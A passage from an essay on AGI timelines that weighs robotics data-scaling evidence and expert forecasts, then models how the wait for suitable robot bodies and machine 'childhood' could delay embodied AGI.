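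But the conversion assumes that developers already know what to do with the computation, whereas LeCun spent about ten years on a way of learning from video that didn't work. It also assumes that more chips mean faster learning, which isn't true of a robot learning in real time. For a physical body, the conversion therefore gives at best a minimum delay.

### How soon robots will be good enough

People in robotics disagree widely about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* cites two forecasts from 2025. In March, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, called general-purpose robots a "few-years-away problem". In September, Brooks wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

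Much of this disagreement is about data. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among leading roboticists over whether to collect more of it or rely on traditional engineering. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot data he knew of, mostly recorded while people steered robots by remote control, amounted to about one year of data. Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but not soon.

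Companies have since turned to people as a cheaper source of data. The start-up Generalist records people who wear sensors while they work. By April 2026 it had half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years, and the basic version of its GEN-1 model learned from these without any robot data. By Goldberg's yardstick, about 1,750 times as much is needed. Closing that gap would take about 11 years if the data doubled every year, or a little over three if it grew tenfold every year. Those figures roughly match Brooks's and Huang's forecasts, so much of their disagreement could be about how fast the data will grow.

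The yardstick may be wrong, because a robot that clears tables doesn't need the broad knowledge that a language model does. A better test is whether robots keep improving as the data grows, and so far they do. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, with estimates of their hand movements. They then taught it five fiddly tasks on a robot with jointed fingers, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on the human video, followed by training on a small amount of matched human and robot data, raised the average success rate by 54% over a model that had neither. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), robots also got better at four tasks with every increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed the same.

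These results weaken one of Goldberg's objections, that video is too flat and too noisy to show exactly how fingers move. Zheng and colleagues' estimates of hand movements were noisy too, but enough data made up for much of the noise. But the model's error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, so going from 10,000 hours to 20,000 helped only about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Steady improvement therefore needs data that grows exponentially.

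Robots also need less practice at each new task than they used to. Generalist's GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on some simple jobs, such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each. The company's previous model had averaged 64%. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which Generalist published in August 2026, reports ten tasks that a robot attempted after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The robot succeeded 59% of the time, and 83% after training on five minutes of data for each task. One robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush could also do it with a banana.

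That is impressive, but Generalist sells the robots' software and chose the tasks, which it describes as simple and short. A robot that fails at two tasks in five is also far from reliable enough to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

Brooks thinks all this data lacks the most important thing, touch. He describes an experiment by the researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and there is no established way to record what they detect and play it back, as there is for sound and pictures. Brooks thinks end-to-end learning worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to capture them.

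Brooks is probably right that robots will need touch to match human hands. But the woman did light the match, and Zheng and colleagues' robot unscrewed bottle caps and worked a syringe guided by three cameras, which is more than his argument would predict from training on video. He would reply, reasonably, that robots in videos often do one thing well and little else, and that turning a good laboratory demonstration into a useful product takes years more.

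Simulation has made less progress with hands than with legs. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for handling things, because tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass of water. Generalist got a real robot to copy demonstrations recorded entirely in a simulator. This doesn't contradict Goldberg, because the robot learned only what to do from the simulator, after gaining the skill to do it from months of learning from real recordings.

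Evidence since 2025 makes Huang's "few years" more believable for simple work, but Brooks's ten years is still quite plausible for delicate work. More data also can't fix the robots' bodies, which Brooks and Sanders both consider part of the problem.

However, a forecast of when good robots will arrive probably overestimates the delay to cognitive AGI. Brooks's forecast is about robots that make a profit. If minds need bodies to learn how the world works, a robot's body only has to be good enough to learn through, and toddlers learn through theirs despite being very clumsy.

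### Whether a machine would need a childhood

The delay might continue even once a good enough body exists. People take about 20 years to grow up, and if intelligence comes from living in the world, a machine might need as long. AGI would then arrive at least two decades after someone builds the right robot.

But many robots can collect experience at the same time. LeCun's four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and a thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect that much experience in a single day. Generalist's recordings already add up to the waking hours of 31 four-year-olds. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of robot experience in four years from its parcel-sorting machines, though that experience is limited to a narrow task.

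Robots can share experience even if they aren't identical. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned to fold clothes on small hobby-grade robots and then did it with two large industrial arms. The model had used those arms for other jobs but had never seen them fold anything. Zheng and colleagues also found that what their model had learned from people helped a different robot with only three fingers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's models to other firms to adapt to their own machines, and says they greatly reduce the data needed for a new task or robot. If experience carries over like this, every robot in the world could help train the same model.

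Pooling helps only with experiences that can happen at the same time. Some learning has to happen in order because each attempt builds on the last. A gardener, for example, has to wait until this spring to learn whether last spring's pruning worked. Christiano's 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice would take about ten weeks for a ten-minute task but 27 years for a day-long one, and adding robots wouldn't shorten either.

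People don't practise day-long tasks 10,000 times, so a much more efficient way of learning exists. GEN-1.5 often needed only one example to learn a short task, which suggests that machines may be starting to learn such tasks efficiently. Before that, it had trained continuously on recordings for more than eight months. That is the best current figure for how long it takes to train a robot, but GEN-1.5's abilities are nowhere near an adult's.

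A reasonable range for this stage is therefore from several months to 20 years. The high end would apply if the crucial lessons were slow ones that couldn't be simulated, such as learning how a friendship or a building project turns out. Even then, developers would have to wait only once, because they could copy the finished mind. The comparison with childhood could also underestimate how long machines would need, because evolution shaped a baby's brain for hundreds of millions of years before the baby was born. Developers might have to raise several machines before one turned out well. If each attempt took two years and the fourth one worked, the stage would take eight years.

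### Why the delays don't simply add

Companies are working on the mental side of AGI and on robots at the same time, so AGI with a body has to wait only for whichever is finished later. Adding the time needed for each would give the right date only if nobody started on the robots until the mental side was finished.

The mental part of the work is everything AGI would need whether or not the claim is true, such as better memory and planning. The physical part is a suitable body, real or simulated. We assume the mental part takes a median of 5 years and the physical part a median of 10, both lognormally distributed with the same spread of 0.9 as before.

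| How the work proceeds | Median for finishing both |
|---|---|
| Side by side, with the two parts fully correlated | 10 years |
| Side by side, with the two parts independent | 12.4 years |
| One after the other, fully correlated | 15 years |
| One after the other, independent | 17.4 years |

Full correlation means that whatever slows one part slows the other in proportion. The physical part then always takes twice as long as the mental part, so it always finishes last and the median is 10 years.

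If the physical and mental parts are independent, either could finish last. After 10 years there is a 50% chance that the physical part is finished and a 78% chance that the mental part is, but only a 39% chance that both are. The chance that both are finished reaches 50% after 12.4 years. The true figure is probably between 10 and 12.4 years, because the two parts share chips, researchers and investors, and a crash in AI funding would slow both.

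If the two parts of the work are independent and done in sequence, the median total is 17.4 years, rather than the 15 years you get by adding their medians. Both distributions are lopsided, so there is a good chance that at least one part runs very late, which raises the median of the total.

In the independent case, needing a body moves the median from 5 years to 12.4, a gap of 7.4 years. But the median delay is only a little over four years, and there is a 29% chance that the robots are ready first and cause no delay. If a forecaster uses the distribution with the 12.4-year median for the body-needed case and gives the claim 30% credence, the combined median is 6.7 years and the 90th percentile is about 22, compared with 7.2 and 33 in the original example.

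At least some of the machine's education, however, has to come after the body exists. If that stage reliably took one year once everything else was ready, the 12.4 years would become 13.4. If it took 20 years, like a human childhood, the total would be 32.4 years, and education would matter much more than the robots.

All of this assumes that work on both parts is already under way. That assumption would be wrong if AGI needed some kind of body or experience that nobody is working on yet.

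### How far AI could speed up the robots

The physical part may take less than 10 years if AI can help with it. In a middle case, AI that can do research arrives in year 5, when robotics still has five years of work left. If AI made all of that work five times as fast, the robots would be ready in year 6.

Some of it won't go any faster, however. If half of the remaining work is research that AI speeds up tenfold, and the other half is building factories, wearing out test hands and collecting experience at the speed of real life, the robots arrive in year 7.75. Making the research infinitely fast would only bring this forward to year 7.5. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part that can't be sped up soon takes up nearly all the time.)

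There are already examples of both kinds of work. NVIDIA says it developed a version of its robot model in 36 hours by generating training data artificially, when collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months. That is about 60 times faster, though the comparison is the company's own and covers one step in making one model. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, even though such data centres are among the best-funded construction projects in the world. A factory for robot hands would have to be designed, built and supplied in much the same way.

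Forecasts of robotics may already include help from AI. Metaculus's forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Their median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, which puts superintelligence around January 2030. That is ten months before the date they gave, in the same month's forecasts, for a general AI that can build a model car. This comparison is rough, because it adds medians and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, some of the forecasters evidently expect extremely capable AI to exist while people are still finishing the robots. Shortening the three-year gap because AI will help therefore probably counts that help twice. Brooks almost certainly didn't assume such help in his ten years, so shortening that figure is fair.

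If the necessity claim is true, the AI that is supposed to build the bodies wouldn't have had one itself. On the narrow version of the claim, it could still write better simulators, design chips and invent training methods. But it would be much worse at working out why a gripper keeps dropping wet plates, so people would have to keep doing that work at their usual speed. For someone who takes the narrow version seriously, year 7.75 is therefore a better guess than year 6 for when the robots arrive.
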